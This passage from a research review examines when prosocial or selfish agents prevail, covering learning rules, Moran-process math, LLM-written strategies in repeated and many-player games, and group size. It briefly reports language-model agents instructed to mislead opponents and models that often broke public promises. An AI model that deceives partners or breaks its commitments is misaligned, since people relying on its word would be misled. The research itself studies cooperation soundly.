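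In one example, a pair gets its highest total, 10, when one agent plays x and gets 2 while the other plays y and gets 8. An agent always gets more by playing y, so selfish partners both play y and get 3 each. They can choose their partners freely, but no selfish partner would keep to a better agreement.

Agents that value only the pair's total have the opposite problem. They accept any outcome that adds up to 10, so they may stay with a partner that always takes 8 and leaves them 2. In general, if selfish agents can sustain an agreement with the highest total, they do at least as well as any other type. Otherwise, some other type can displace them. Types that value only the total are safe if every way of reaching the highest total splits it equally.

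The paper identifies two kinds of preference that do at least as well as any rival, whatever their share of the population, as long as agents can see each other's types. "Morally constrained selfish" agents insist on the highest total payoff and, among the outcomes that achieve it, want the one that gives them the most. "Parochial efficient" agents care only about interactions with their own type, where they want the highest total payoff.

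In the example, parochial agents pair with one another, toss a coin for the roles and earn 5 on average, while selfish agents earn 3. This gap of 2 is the same whatever the mix of the two types, so there is no threshold, and selfish agents do not linger as they do among FMTL learners. An FMTL learner raises its selfish partner's payoff along with its own, while parochial agents keep the benefits of cooperation among themselves.

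Leaving a bad partner is riskier when agents' types are hidden. Suppose a morally constrained agent earns 2 in its present pair and could earn 3 with another of its kind. If it leaves, its new partner is of its own kind with probability r, and otherwise is of a type that cuts the agent's average to 1. Leaving then yields 3r + (1 − r) = 1 + 2r on average, which is more than 2 only if r is above one half, so a kind of critical mass is needed again. Morally constrained types can also lose in many games where the best total requires unequal roles.

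Parochial agents keep their advantage because they put no value on a match with another type, so any chance of finding their own kind is worth taking. But the model assumes that agents lose nothing by searching for partners, and it does not show how they would reach a stable set of pairings. It would also be hard to train a learning agent to care only about its own type unless its reward revealed its partner's type.

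The paper also shows that no fixed weight on the partner's payoff strictly between 0 and 1 succeeds in every game. For example, an agent with a weight of 0.9 defects in a single-round donation game with b = 1.1 and c = 1, because it values its partner's gain at 0.99, less than the 1 it would give up. A pair of such agents therefore misses out on the gains from cooperation. FMTL and the two successful preferences don't use fixed weights. An FMTL learner's concern for the total depends on the current payoff gap, and a parochial agent's depends on the partner's type. A morally constrained agent considers its own share only among outcomes with the highest total.

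### What the view depends on

FMTL requires information about the partner's payoff. McAvoy and colleagues point out that a learner only has to judge whether a candidate strategy would improve its objective, not by how much. But the formula for ω also uses the current gap between the two payoffs, so the learner needs at least a rough estimate of its size. Assistants that work for different users and are anonymous to one another may not have that estimate.

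*Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory* (Glynatsi, McAvoy and Hilbe, 2024) examines how poor payoff information affects cooperation when players copy each other's strategies in a repeated donation game. It does not study FMTL. When players compared average payoffs over all their games, they cooperated 52% of the time if the benefit was three times the cost and 98% if it was ten times the cost. When they compared only the payoffs from their last round, these figures fell to 37% and 51%. Remembering two or three recent payoffs was enough to restore most of the lost cooperation.

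The researchers also tuned FMTL to each game by trying 100 values of σ and generally choosing the one that earned the FMTL learner the most against a selfish partner. This favours FMTL in the comparison, although a single value of 0.25 gave qualitatively similar results in all the main examples.

The same two agents must also stay together while they learn. If partners changed at every step, most of the benefit of teaching would go to others, as with the LOLA learners in the stag hunt. The results also come from pairs, and McAvoy and colleagues note that each player has less influence in a larger group, where it can punish a defector only by withholding cooperation from everybody. In *Unilateral incentive alignment in two-agent stochastic games*, McAvoy, Sehwag and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to games in which the players' actions also change the situation they face. They found that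 one agent can still steer its partner towards good and equal outcomes while protecting itself from exploitation, but these games also have only two agents.

Letting learners adapt to each other for a long time before selection compares them is not enough to favour prosocial learners if agents cannot respond to each other's past moves. Couto and colleagues did this, but the only strategies in their main model were to cooperate or to defect. In most of their prisoner's dilemmas, selection favoured learners that responded ever more strongly to their own payoffs, and average payoffs fell. The exceptions were games with little temptation to defect on a cooperator, where occasional cooperation made a partner more likely to cooperate too, so a more erratic learner could still compete.

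FMTL has also been tested against only one fairly simple kind of selfish learner, which makes small changes and ignores how its partner will react. McAvoy and colleagues cite earlier simulations in which selfish learners were more likely to settle on mutual defection if they could make only small changes. A selfish learner that anticipated its partner's learning, as LOLA does, might not give FMTL the same opportunity.

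The type that replaces selfish learning need not be prosocial. *Outlearning extortioners* reports that a player with a suitable fixed strategy can steer a self-interested learner towards fairness and cooperation, though with some of these strategies the result depends on where the learner starts. McAvoy and colleagues also tested a learner that tries to raise the pair's total payoff only when it earns at least twice as much as its partner, and otherwise tries to get closer to that ratio. Against selfish learners in the donation game, its average payoff was 1.18 and theirs was 0.59. An FMTL learner gets about 1 from the same partners, so the extortionate type would initially spread faster in a selfish population. It might do badly once common, because two such learners cannot both earn twice as much as each other.

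Extortion works on partners that pursue only their own payoff, but people often have other aims too. McAvoy and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which 60 students played 60 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against computer programs, without knowing what they were playing against. One program was strongly extortionate and another strongly generous. Both gave participants the same financial incentive to cooperate more, so selfish learners should have learned to cooperate equally with each. Participants began by cooperating 31% of the time with both programs. By the end, they cooperated 85% of the time with the generous program but only 33% with the extortionate one, as FMTL would predict. The difference disappeared when participants knew from the start that their opponent was a computer.

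## Whether the starting mixture decides the outcome among language-model agents

The three views make different predictions for a population that starts with more selfish agents. If one type earns more at every mixture, it should win regardless of the starting mixture. If the outcome depends on a critical mass, a mostly selfish population should end differently from a mostly prosocial one. Researchers have tested this with language models by giving some agents an aggressive attitude and others a cooperative one, and varying the starting number of each.

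Most of these populations had only 12 agents. In a group that small, the starting mixture affects the outcome even when there is no critical mass, so the results are easy to misread without knowing the random process that produced them.

### The Moran process

The replicator equation describes a share that moves smoothly towards the better-paid type. The Moran process follows individual agents in a population of fixed size N. Each step has three parts:

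1. Every agent plays every other agent, and its total payoff becomes its fitness.
2. One agent produces a copy of itself. Fitter agents have a proportionally higher chance of being the one.
3. The copy replaces a randomly chosen agent.

*The Cooperation Ceiling* (2026) points out that no agent decides anything in this process. If no new types appear, the steps repeat until every agent has the same type. This happens even when the replicator equation predicts a lasting mixture, although Traulsen and Hauert note that the average wait then grows exponentially with the population size N.

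Let γ_j be the selfish agents' payoff divided by the prosocial agents' payoff when there are j prosocial agents. Starting from i prosocial agents, the probability that they take over is

φ_i = (1 + Σ_{k=1}^{i−1} γ₁γ₂…γ_k) / (1 + Σ_{k=1}^{N−1} γ₁γ₂…γ_k).

If both types always earn the same, every γ_j is 1 and the formula reduces to i/N. A type with no advantage therefore takes over 33% of the time if it starts with four of 12 agents, and 67% if it starts with eight. These two figures are the baselines for the experiments below.

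A steady advantage moves the results away from the baselines, but the start still matters. Suppose prosocial agents earn 10% more than selfish ones at every mixture, so there is no critical mass. The formula still gives selfish agents a 22% chance of taking over if they start with four agents and a 53% chance if they start with eight. In a very large population, they would die out from either start. Showing a critical mass therefore requires evidence that the better-paid type changes with the mixture, not just that different starts lead to different end states.

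Chance matters less as the population grows. Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert (2005), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics*, showed that the Moran process in large populations approaches a version of the replicator equation with the same rest points but a different speed. *Dynamical compatibility for finite and infinite population models used in genetics* (2025) cautions that this convergence requires assumptions about how the model scales with population size, and that the link between finite and infinite models is weaker than one might expect.

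### Strategies written in advance

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write complete strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each request specified an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude, and the researchers used three styles of prompt. The Default prompt described the game directly. Refine also had the model criticise and rewrite its strategy. Prose presented the dilemma as a real-world situation, such as a trade negotiation, and only then introduced the game.

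The researchers collected 25 strategies for each combination of model, prompt and attitude, and ChatGPT-4o turned them into programs. Each match lasted 1,000 rounds. In each round, two cooperators got 3 points each, two defectors got 1 each, and a lone defector got 5 while its partner got nothing. An agent's type was its attitude, and for every match the agent drew one of that attitude's 25 strategies at random.

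With ChatGPT-4o and the Default prompt, the average payoffs per round were:

| | against aggressive | against cooperative | against neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| an aggressive agent earns | 1.81 | 2.09 | 2.26 |
| a cooperative agent earns | 1.55 | 3.00 | 2.99 |
| a neutral agent earns | 1.55 | 2.99 | 2.99 |

Cooperative and neutral strategies were nearly indistinguishable, since both usually opened by cooperating and then reciprocated. An aggressive agent earned less against them than they earned against each other, so a few aggressive agents could not invade. A few cooperative agents could not invade an aggressive population either, because aggressive agents earned more than cooperative ones against aggressive opponents. The population is therefore bistable. If cooperative and neutral agents are treated as one type, the rest-point formula gives a critical aggressive share of 76%, above which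 aggressive agents take over.

In a population of 12, the tipping point is lower because agents do not play themselves. If eight are aggressive, each aggressive agent has seven aggressive opponents out of 11, while each other agent has eight. This difference makes all three attitudes earn about 1.94.

Willis and colleagues used this exact mixture. They ran the Moran process 100 times from each of two starting populations, one with four agents of each attitude and the other with eight aggressive, two cooperative and two neutral agents. The table shows how often aggressive agents took over.

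| Model | Prompt | Starting with 4 aggressive agents | Starting with 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | Default | 14% | 66% |
| ChatGPT-4o | Refine | 19% | 49% |
| ChatGPT-4o | Prose | 13% | 35% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Default | 4% | 36% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Refine | 16% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Prose | 14% | 41% |

The first row fits the critical-mass view. Aggressive agents were at a clear disadvantage when they made up a third of the population, but at almost no disadvantage when they made up two thirds. The Moran formula gives 21% and 61% for these payoffs, which is reasonably close to the observed results for 100 runs.

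The second row has a different explanation. ChatGPT-4o's refined cooperative strategies earned more than its aggressive ones against every kind of opponent, so there was no critical mass. The starting mixture mattered because chance plays a large part among 12 agents.

### Newer models

In May 2026, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Google models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, using 500 runs for each condition. From the balanced start, an all-cooperative population was the most common result in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt. An all-neutral population was the most common in the other two. (The first version of the paper reported nine, because some of Gemini 3.1 Pro's sets of strategies were incomplete.)

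This count is not very informative, since cooperative and neutral agents behave so similarly that which of them wins is often a matter of luck. The rate of aggressive takeover is more informative. It was 2% to 27% from the balanced start (baseline 33%) and 12% to 65% from the aggressive-majority start (baseline 67%).

In the May experiment, each company's model turned its own strategies into code, so differences in programming skill could have looked like differences in attitude. In August, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) removed this problem in *Not a Monolith* by having GPT-5.4 Mini code all the strategies from four Chinese models: DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.1.

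Cooperative agents were the most common winners in only six of 12 combinations, but in nine after a different model rewrote the code for about a tenth of the strategies. Every change in the most common winner was between cooperative and neutral agents, and the rate of aggressive takeover moved by at most 4 percentage points. The models' strategies differed more in how well they resisted an aggressive majority. When aggressive agents started as the majority, they took over in 17% of runs with Kimi's Default strategies but 70% with GLM's Prose strategies.

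Together, the three studies report payoffs for 30 combinations of model and prompt. In all 30, cooperative agents earned more than aggressive agents against cooperative partners, so a few aggressive agents could not invade a cooperative population. In 21, cooperative agents also earned more against aggressive partners, so there was no critical mass above which aggressive agents would do better. The other nine had such a critical mass, though in three of these, aggressive agents outearned cooperative ones against aggressive partners by less than 0.05 per round.

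The next table compares some of these combinations. Its critical shares come from the rest-point formula, with the cooperative agents' payoffs used for both non-aggressive attitudes.

| Model and prompt | Critical aggressive share | Aggressive takeovers, starting with 4 | Starting with 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Prose | 68% | 24% | 65% |
| GLM-5.1, Prose | 71% | 21% | 70% |
| Qwen3-Max, Default | above 99.9% | 1% | 19% |
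| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Default | none | 2% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Refine | none | 23% | 59% |

Gemini's Prose strategies and Claude's refined ones gave similar results for different reasons. Claude's cooperative agents earned roughly 10% more than its aggressive agents whether the starting mixture was balanced or mostly aggressive, but with only 12 agents, an advantage that small often isn't enough to overcome bad luck. Gemini's cooperative agents earned more than its aggressive agents from the balanced start but less from the aggressive-majority start.

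In a very large population, Claude's cooperative agents would win from any starting mixture, while Gemini's would win only if the aggressive share began below about 68%. None of the nine critical shares is lower than that, so the replicator equation predicts that even a population that starts two-thirds aggressive would become cooperative, though for Gemini that start is only just below the threshold.

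Refining Claude's strategies raised the rate of aggressive takeovers from 12% to 59% but made them much less harmful. Under the Default prompt, two aggressive agents defected on each other throughout and earned 1.00 each per round, a third of what cooperative pairs earned. After refinement, they earned 2.43, about four fifths of the cooperative payoff. The increase in takeovers therefore greatly overstates the harm, because the refined strategies were labelled aggressive but mostly did not behave that way.

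### Why a few cooperators can be enough

Qwen's Default strategies show most simply why the critical share can be so high. The aggressive ones always defected. The cooperative ones lost the first round to them and then defected too, as tit-for-tat does. Over a match of L rounds, the total payoffs are

- 3L for each of two cooperative agents,
- L − 1 for a cooperative agent against an aggressive one,
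- L + 4 for an aggressive agent against a cooperative one, and
- L for each of two aggressive agents.

With these totals, the rest-point formula gives a critical cooperative share of

x* = 1/(2L − 3).

With 1,000 rounds, cooperative agents need to make up only about 0.05% of a large population to out-earn aggressive ones, because each loses one point to every aggressive opponent but gains about 2,000 from meeting another cooperator. The aggressive takeover rates in the table, 1% and 19%, are about what chance alone would produce. The Moran formula predicts 1% and 20%.

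The critical share rises as matches get shorter, from about 6% with ten rounds to a third with three. With two rounds or fewer, constant defection wins from any starting mixture. Match length can therefore determine which of the three views is right, even when the two strategies stay the same.

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) used much shorter matches in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* and had the models choose every move. Matches averaged about nine rounds in some tournaments and 1.3 in another. OpenAI's models stayed highly cooperative and did very badly in hostile conditions. But every kind of agent started in equal numbers, so the tournaments do not test the effect of the starting mixture.

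### Mistakes favour aggression

The three Moran studies also tested each combination with noise, which gave every move a 10% chance of flipping. A single mistake can lead two cooperative strategies to retaliate against each other for many rounds. Willis and colleagues suggest that noise also makes aggression harder to detect, because a defection might be an accident.

From the balanced start, noise made aggressive takeover more common in all 30 combinations. The largest increase was for Qwen's Default strategies, from 1% to 44%. From the aggressive-majority start, the takeover rate for these strategies rose from 19% to 77%. Both noisy results are above their baselines, so aggressive agents had the advantage whether they began as a third or two thirds of the population. With Kimi's refined strategies, the noisy results were 25% and 55%, both below their baselines, so aggressive agents were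 at a disadvantage from both starts.

The clearest sign of a critical mass would be aggressive agents finishing well below the baseline from the smaller start and well above it from the larger one. None of the 30 combinations showed this pattern, with or without noise. But a population of 12 is poorly suited to detecting one. Even with 11 of the 12 agents aggressive, the Moran formula gives a 92% chance of takeover for ChatGPT-4o's Default strategies, almost exactly the baseline.

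Larger populations would provide a clearer test, as they do for simpler kinds of coordination. *Indirect tipping* (2026) studied language-model agents that settle on a shared convention, and a committed minority can switch everyone to a different one. The size of the minority needed to cause the switch became more predictable as the population grew.

### Agents that read each other's programs

Strategies in the Moran studies never changed once written, but Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, let agents rewrite theirs. Two copies of the model Kimi-K2 each wrote a program to play a ten-round game, and each program could read the other's code. The agents repeated this ten times, reading the opponent's previous program and the results so far before writing a new one.

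The prompts created three types of agent. Payoff maximisers sought only the highest score for themselves. Deceptive agents had the same goal but were also instructed to mislead opponents when that helped. Cooperative agents also maximised their own score, but without deceiving or exploiting anyone, so they were not prosocial learners in the strict sense.

The researchers averaged the payoffs over ten runs of each pairing and put them into the replicator equation. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, an all-cooperative population and an all-deceptive one were both stable, so the starting mixture determined which one the population reached.

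The second game was the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid and collect coins of two colours. A player gains 1 for a coin of its own colour and loses 2 when the opponent takes one. Payoff maximisers won from every starting mixture, even though the model and the three prompts were the same as in the first game, where the outcome depended on a critical mass.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that the difference comes from how hard it is to write a program that rewards cooperation and punishes defection. In the prisoner's dilemma, a few lines of tit-for-tat are enough, and the agents' programs became simpler over time. In the Coin Game, a program also has to plan movements around the grid.

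Being able to read the opponent's code may have mattered less than the set-up suggests. Programs used this ability most in the first of the ten repetitions and much less afterwards, as agents came to rely on opponents' past behaviour. The evidence is also limited to one model and ten runs per pairing.

### Prompted attitudes and selfish learners

Agents prompted to be aggressive differ from selfish learners, which would drop aggression wherever it earned less, as it usually did in these experiments. The success of cooperative strategies therefore shows that retaliation makes aggression unprofitable in long matches between pairs. It leaves open whether agents who care about others would beat agents who cooperate only for their own gain.

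Drawing strategies at random also protected cooperative agents, because an aggressive agent used all 25 of its strategies equally often, including the bad ones. Willis and colleagues chose this design to prevent selection among strategies with the same attitude. If users could copy a single successful program, they would soon abandon the weak aggressive strategies, and the remaining ones might do better than the averages suggest.

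Starting conditions other than the mixture of attitudes can also matter. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, gave all 12 agents in a population the same model and instructions. In each round, a donor could give up some of its resources, and the recipient got twice that amount. No two agents met more than once, but donors learned how recipients had treated others. After 12 rounds, the richer half survived, and new agents saw the survivors' strategies before writing their own.

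Over ten generations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet populations earned far more on average than those of GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Flash. But outcomes also varied between runs of the same model, depending partly on the strategies the first generation wrote, even though every agent began with the same goal.

Retaliation in all these experiments affects only the agent that provoked it, unlike in the many-player games that Willis and colleagues later ran with hundreds of agents.

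## Whether group size decides the contest

In a larger group with one shared good, an agent that stops contributing to punish a free-rider hurts everyone else too. Prosocial agents may therefore lose the protection that retaliation gives them in pairs, even if neither the models nor their instructions change. Willis and colleagues tested this in their study of hundreds of agents by running the same strategies in groups of different sizes.

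### Three games and 9,216 strategies

In all three of their games, every player either cooperates or defects in each of 20 rounds. The first is the linear public goods game, with a multiplier of k = 2. The second is a collective-risk game, in which at least half the group has to contribute 1 each. If enough do, everyone receives 2, and non-contributors also keep their 1. Otherwise, the contributions are wasted. The third is a common-pool game, in which players harvest from a stock that regrows, and a defector takes twice as much as a cooperator.

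Three small models, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini, wrote the strategies, first in plain language and then as programs. Each produced 512 strategies for each attitude in each game. The researchers asked for altruistic, benevolent, collective or prosocial strategies for the Collective attitude, and individualistic, opportunistic, self-interested or selfish ones for the Selfish attitude. They left these words undefined, as a user might.

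The words mostly had the intended effect. Strategies written for one word usually behaved more like others with the same attitude than like those with the opposite one. The exception was "collective", for which all three models wrote strategies that were closer to the Selfish ones in the common-pool game.

The programs receive the number of opponents who cooperated but not their identities, and they cannot communicate. They respond to events within a game but never revise their own rules, so a Selfish agent here is not a learner in the strict sense.

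### Welfare at each mixture

For each model, the researchers drew 200 samples of every possible mixture of attitudes, in groups of 4 to 256, and recorded the average payoff.

In the public goods game, welfare for two of the three models collapsed when the Collective share fell to about 40%. If roles were fixed, the average payoff would fall linearly and still be 1.4 at that share.

Most of the programs are conditional cooperators, which cooperate only if enough others do. Willis and colleagues published the most typical program for each model and attitude. GPT's typical Collective program cooperates in the first round and keeps cooperating as long as at least half the group cooperated in the previous round. Its typical Selfish program defects in the first two rounds, starts cooperating once at least half of its opponents have cooperated twice in a row, and defects again in the last round.

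In a group of 32 Collective and 32 Selfish agents, half the group cooperates in the first two rounds, and everyone cooperates from the third round to the nineteenth. The average payoff is 1.93 per round. If one Collective agent becomes Selfish, only 31 agents cooperate in the first round. The Collective agents then stop cooperating, so nobody cooperates again, and the average payoff falls to 1.02.

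Real groups contained many different rules, which is presumably why the drop was not at exactly one half. Claude's typical Collective program, for example, cooperates 70% of the time even when only a quarter to a half of its opponents cooperated in the previous round. Gemini's groups held up best, probably because its Selfish strategies were the most likely to open with cooperation.

The collective-risk game has a different curve, because contributions beyond the required half are unnecessary. A group earns 2.5 per agent if exactly half contribute, but only 2 if all do. In a February 2026 version of the study, which used six mostly older models and an "exploitative" attitude, Claude and Gemini groups did best when about half the strategies were Collective. GPT-5 Mini did very badly in groups of 16 or more. Some of its strategies relied on agents taking turns to contribute, although the agents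 had no way to agree on an order. These strategies punished the group when others did not follow the expected order.

In the common-pool game from the same version, groups of Claude, Gemini or GPT agents earned close to the minimum unless most strategies were Collective. If everybody defects in a single round, the stock is emptied. Only Claude's all-Collective groups reached the highest possible welfare at every group size.

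These results support the critical-mass view as far as welfare is concerned. They do not show which attitude would spread.

### Letting users copy one another

In the second part of the study, the 512 users start evenly divided among the models and attitudes. In each generation, they play in random groups of 4 or 64 and then tend to copy peers with higher payoffs. The researchers ran this process 100 times, for 2,000 generations each.

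In the public goods game with groups of four, the Collective share averaged 40%, and the population captured 65% of the possible welfare, measured from the worst possible outcome to the best. With groups of 64, these figures fell to 11% and 4%. Users played four games per generation in these runs. The researchers also tried 16 games and found little difference. The results with 16 games were:

| Game | Collective share, groups of 4 | Groups of 64 | Welfare captured, groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
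|---|---|---|---|---|
| public goods | 40% | 10% | 63% | 4% |
| collective risk | 19% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| common pool | 54% | 20% | 90% | 14% |

Populations with groups of 64 gained essentially nothing from cooperation in the collective-risk game, even though they reached 23% of the possible welfare. The worst outcome in this game is narrowly missing the target, because all the contributions are then wasted. A group of 64 in which nobody contributes avoids that waste, and so already gets about 24% of the possible welfare.

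The results for groups of 64 mostly fit the view that selfish types take over. However, the runs began with equal numbers of Collective and Selfish agents, so they do not show what would happen to a few Selfish agents in a Collective population.

The results for groups of four don't fit any of the three views neatly. Most runs probably ended with a mixture of the two attitudes. The average Collective share was 40%, with a reported uncertainty of only about 2 percentage points. If 40 runs had ended all-Collective and 60 all-Selfish, the uncertainty would have been about 5 points.

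### Why small groups help

Willis and colleagues offer two explanations, one of which is group selection. By chance, some small groups contain only Collective agents. These groups do very well, and other users copy their members. When half the population is Collective, one in 16 groups of four is entirely Collective, compared with about one in 18 quintillion groups of 64.

All-Collective groups that form by chance do not by themselves favor Collective agents, however. With fixed roles, a Selfish agent is as likely as a Collective one to be grouped with three contributors, and it earns more there. Chance groupings help Collective agents only if replacing one of them with a Selfish agent would have undermined the group's cooperation.

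The other explanation is that one agent's choice has more influence in a small group. To show how much more, the table uses GPT's two typical programs and gives the difference in total payoff over 20 rounds between a Collective and a Selfish agent with the same companions.

| Collective companions | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| too few for one more to make up half the group | −0.5 | −1.0 |
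| exactly one short of half the group | +16.5 | +16.0 |
| already half the group or more | −1.5 | −2.9 |
| highest possible chance of being exactly one short | 44% | 10% |

An agent gains about the same amount from being decisive in groups of 4 and 64, but in a group of 64 it is rarely decisive and loses more when it isn't. If the population contained only these two programs, Collective agents in groups of four would spread from a share of about 1% and settle at about 82%. In groups of 64, they would earn less than Selfish agents at almost every mixture, and about as much when they made up just under half the population.

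The simulations, which also included the other models' strategies, showed a similar contrast. In the public goods game with groups of four, GPT's Collective and Selfish strategies each ended with 8% of the population. With groups of 64, the Collective strategies ended with 7% and the Selfish strategies with 66%.

The runs with 16 games per generation also support this explanation over luck. With more games, a Collective agent is much less likely to meet only its own kind in a generation. If cooperation had depended on such luck, the Collective share should have dropped, but it stayed at 40%.

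### How readily users copy success

The results also depend on the selection strength β, which sets how strongly users respond to a difference in payoff. In the usual formula for this kind of copying, a user copies a peer that earned Δ more with probability

1/(1 + e^(−βΔ)).

For a lead of 0.5, the probability is 53% at β = 0.25, 62% at β = 1 and 88% at β = 4. The results above use β = 1. The next table shows the Collective share and then the welfare captured for weaker and stronger selection.

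| Game | Group size | β = 0.25 | β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| public goods | 4 | 53%, 71% | 18%, 49% |
| public goods | 64 | 23%, 19% | 4%, 1% |
| collective risk | 4 | 26%, 67% | 24%, 56% |
| collective risk | 64 | 24%, 26% | 3%, 24% |
| common pool | 4 | 61%, 83% | 12%, 94% |
| common pool | 64 | 36%, 24% | 6%, 8% |

In every game and at every selection strength tested, groups of 64 ended with fewer Collective agents and less welfare than groups of four. But selection strength (β) also matters. In public goods games with groups of four, raising β from 0.25 to 4 reduced the share of Collective agents by 35 percentage points, slightly more than increasing group size from 4 to 64 did at β = 1.

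Part of this effect is mechanical, because when β is close to zero, users copy almost at random and the average Collective share stays near its starting value of one half. At high β, users are also nearly as likely to copy a type that earns slightly more as one that earns far more. This hurts a type like GPT's Collective program, which usually earns slightly less than its rival but occasionally earns far more.

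The common-pool game with groups of four shows why the Collective share can't be used as a measure of welfare. At β = 4, only 12% of agents were Collective, yet the population captured 94% of the possible welfare. Another 87% of agents used Gemini's Selfish strategies, which managed the stock well in small groups.

The February version used harsher selection. The 64 users with the highest payoffs kept their strategies, and the rest copied others in proportion to payoff. In groups of 64, an exploitative type was the most common at the end of every run in all three games. In groups of four, the same was true of every public goods and collective-risk run, but Collective types were the most common in every common-pool run. Small groups therefore did not reliably protect the Collective attitude, although they again had higher welfare in all three games.

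### More players, or less return on each contribution

Willis and colleagues kept the multiplier k at 2 as the group grew. A contributor therefore got back half of its unit in a group of four but only about 3% in a group of 64, which raised the free-rider's advantage, 1 − k/n. The experiment changed the number of players and the private return on a contribution together, so it can't separate their effects.

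GPT's typical programs, which do not take k into account, show how much this could matter. With k = 32 in groups of 64, a contributor would get back half of each unit it gave, as in the groups of four. The decisive agent would then gain about 557 instead of 16 over 20 rounds, because the whole group's cooperation would be worth much more. Collective agents would die out if they started below about 31% of the population and would otherwise settle at about 66%, so the large group would have a critical mass instead of a near-certain Selfish victory.

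Self-interested reinforcement learners face a similar limit. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* analyses a public goods game with a prosperous state, with multiplier r_A, and a degraded state, with a lower multiplier r_B. The chance of degradation equals the fraction of the group that defects, and the environment recovers only after everyone cooperates.

Suppose everyone else in a group of n always cooperates and contributing costs 1. An agent that defects once saves 1 − r_A/n. With probability 1/n, it also causes a degraded round, which costs it r_A − r_B. If the agent gives the next round a weight γ relative to the present one, defecting doesn't pay as long as

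n < r_A + γ(r_A − r_B).

With r_A = 6, r_B = 2 and γ = 0.9, the limit on group size n is 9.6, so groups of nine can sustain cooperation without any prosocial agents, but groups of ten cannot. If both multipliers grew in proportion to n, however, group size would cancel out of the condition and make no difference.

*Perceptual rationality* compared small groups in an evolutionary model, using a multiplier adjusted for group size. Groups of four and five behaved much alike, while groups of three cooperated more easily. This range is too narrow to show what happens in groups of 64. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) also kept the private return constant, at 0.4 in its main simulations of language-model societies, and tested groups of three to eight. But its group-size test examined the gap between what agents perceived and what they did, so it does not show whether larger groups contributed less.

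In practice, the effect of group size will depend on the resource. If a shared service has a fixed capacity, each additional assistant leaves less for the others, whereas jointly maintained software can be as useful to each of a thousand users as to each of ten. The decline that Willis and colleagues found is a better guide to fixed-capacity services than to shared software.

### The size of the population

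Group size is the number of agents that play together, and population size is the number that can copy one another. Willis and colleagues kept the population at 512 users, so chance in a small population does not explain their result. But population size can have the opposite effect from group size.

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) kept groups at six players and varied the population. Each player started with 40 units and could put 0, 2 or 4 of them into a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool fell short of the 120-unit target, everyone lost their savings with probability p. The players were five language models, which chose every move themselves. The researchers measured what each pair of models earned in mixed groups and used these payoffs to simulate which of the models users would copy.

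With a population of six, everyone was in the same group. Unless disaster was certain, an agent that contributed less than its companions did better than them, whether or not the group succeeded. Selection therefore favoured Qwen3-235B, which tended to contribute its share for nine rounds and nothing in the last. When a group entered the last round needing one more round of fair contributions to reach the target, Qwen contributed nothing 92% of the time. At p = 0.9, groups selected in this way reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% for models chosen at random.

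With a population of 30, an agent's success depended on its average result across many groups, including groups that failed because of that agent. In this population, selection favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at moderate and high risk. Gemini contributed exactly its fair share almost every time. The switch to Gemini occurred with as few as seven or eight agents. At low risk, Qwen won in both populations.

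As in the river game with five agents, prosocial agents do better when users compare results across groups instead of within them. Huynh and colleagues also cite Celiktemel and colleagues (2026), who let the prompts of language-model agents evolve. The prompts came to favor defection when selection acted on individuals but stayed prosocial when it acted on groups.

Chance also matters less in larger populations, as in the Moran process. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, simulated agents that met in pairs and earned points for choosing the same word. In small populations, chance often decided which of two words everyone adopted. Above a certain size, the same word won every time the population reached agreement. That size ranged from two to about 10,000 agents, depending on the model and the words. Agents in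 this coordination game had nothing to gain from defecting, so the study leaves open whether selfish agents would benefit.

Some failures of cooperation hardly depend on population size. *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied agents that shared one policy on grids from 30 × 30 to 50 × 50. As the agents explored more, cooperation declined in much the same way on every grid size.

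### Anonymity, promises and the choice of actions

In the study by Willis and colleagues, agents are anonymous, cannot talk and have only two actions. Each restriction could make large groups look worse than they need to be.

Reputation is the usual remedy for anonymity. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* also examines a donation game in which agents can sometimes see whether a partner has a good reputation. Self-interested learners can sustain cooperation with partners in good standing when

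γq > c/b,

where q is the chance of seeing a partner's reputation, and c and b are the cost and benefit of cooperating. With b = 2, c = 1 and γ = 0.9, agents need to see it about 56% of the time. The condition does not include the size of the population.

Information may still travel too slowly in a large population. *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) tested a method called COOPER in networks of 10, 30 and 60 agents that played a donation game. At every size, COOPER produced more cooperation than the methods it was compared with, but it produced less in the larger networks after the same amount of experience. News about an agent took fewer than two steps on average to reach another agent in a network of 10, and about three in a network of 60, so the agents' estimates of one another's reputations took longer to settle in the larger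 network.

Both results concern pairs, where an agent can refuse to help a particular partner. Agents cannot do this in a public goods game with two actions, so large groups would need to identify offenders and respond to them individually, for example by fining or excluding them.

The evidence gives little reason to expect that talking would help. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) let nine language models make public promises before acting, in groups of three to ten. The models often broke their promises, and lying did not become clearly more or less common as groups grew. In one game, the lying rate varied by only 5.9 percentage points across all group sizes.

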